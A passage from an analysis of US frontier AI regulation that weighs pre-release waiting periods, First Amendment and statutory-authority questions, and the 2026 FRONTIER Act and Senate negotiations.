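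The tested product must also be close enough to the one people use, which is harder to ensure for a model than for a pill. Salvador proposes supervising a model from before training until after release. The FRONTIER Act would instead require a new report after a substantial modification, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for what counts as substantial. At its recent pace, OpenAI would release two or three flagship models in that time.

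A compulsory wait is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying useful models. Nobody has good figures for either, but a rough calculation shows what they would need to be. Suppose delaying a model by 30 days costs its developer and users $200 million, and shorter delays cost proportionately less. The table shows the number of releases per disaster prevented at which a wait would break even.

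| Damage from one disaster | Every model waits 30 days | 95% of models wait 3 days, the rest 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | One disaster in 5 releases | One in 34 |
| $10 billion | One in 50 | One in 345 |

In this example, clearing harmless models early makes the wait nearly seven times easier to justify, provided that the quick check doesn't miss dangerous ones. Merger agencies can do the same for harmless deals through early termination. An opponent of waiting periods could accept these figures and still doubt that officials would release models early, because the merger agencies suspended early termination for four years.

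The last worry is that foreign developers will release first. Britain's institute found that open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four months in hacking ability. If a foreign rival were that far behind, a 30-day wait would cut an American developer's lead in the public market to about three months. A 90-day wait would use up most of the lead, leaving about one month. American officials and selected partners could still use the model during the wait, so a short one looks acceptable on this evidence.

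Foreign customers may care more about reliability than about a month's delay. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the Fable 5 order left them choosing between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open-source models, largely Chinese, that are somewhat less advanced. A predictable wait before release would worry a German bank less than the chance of losing a model it already uses. China also makes its own developers wait before they open a service to the public.

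### Free speech and the need for a statute

A *prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts are much more suspicious of such bans than of penalties afterwards, and some critics described the export order against Anthropic as one, according to *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*

Whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. The closest case dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. The appeal judges' reasoning covered only source code, which people can read, and not the object code that computers run. The dispute ended without a binding precedent.

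Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and what people write with the model's help, but not the model's weights. They think an approval rule would survive a First Amendment challenge even if model releases were protected, as long as it included proper procedures. Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

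First Amendment law could favour a fixed waiting period over open-ended approval. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either allow a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and required a prompt ruling from the judge. A 30-day wait followed by a government lawsuit would fit those conditions fairly well, but an approval process that could keep a model off the market indefinitely would not. However, a court might treat a rule on AI models as ordinary product safety regulation and not apply the film standard.

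An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the *major questions doctrine*, courts expect a statute to give clear permission before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that requiring approval for AI models would take a new law. In June, the Commerce Department imposed controls under an existing export statute instead of a new law, and it lifted them before any court ruled on whether the statute authorized them.

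Mark and Scher warn that agencies write rules slowly compared with the pace of AI. If Congress put every technical threshold into a new statute, the thresholds would soon be out of date. But developers could challenge each threshold if Congress left them to an agency, as businesses did with the merger form.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered stronger rules than those now before the House. A December 2024 bill, summarised in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created a federal office to review models and banned the release of risky ones, but it lapsed. A 2025 bill would have had the Energy Department test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would have had 90 days to start the programme, but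 this was not a waiting period for developers.

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published on 4 June 2026, contains no advance notice period for new models. A developer would have to publish a report before or when it releases a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California also allows developers to publish a report on launch day.

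The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that a House Democratic commission on AI did not support it as written. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, worried that it did too little to protect innovation, and he favoured overriding more state law.

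In July the same representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. The bill keeps the launch-day report. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The term roughly means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

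The time limits in the bill apply to the government's order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

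In the earlier example, a developer plans to give its model to partners on 31 March 2027. The bill would require the largest developers to hire a licensed assessor with access to their records at any time, but it would not entitle officials to see the model beforehand. If the assessor concluded on 21 March that the model's hacking ability posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary by 24 March. A provisional order issued that day would last until 8 May, and a final order issued on 8 May would last until 6 August. If the Secretary did nothing, the developer could go ahead on 31 March.

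The bill would therefore allow orders restricting some models before release, without a waiting period, but only if the assessor was examining the model at the right time and the danger met a high standard. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, though they might try to give a different reason for using them.

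The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, cancelled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, and negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. One idea was to let the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

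Among other senators, John Kennedy proposed a "kill switch" for AI, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these plans had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

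The main Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). A week later, Cantwell published her own principles, which also included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Aidala, but a bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools.
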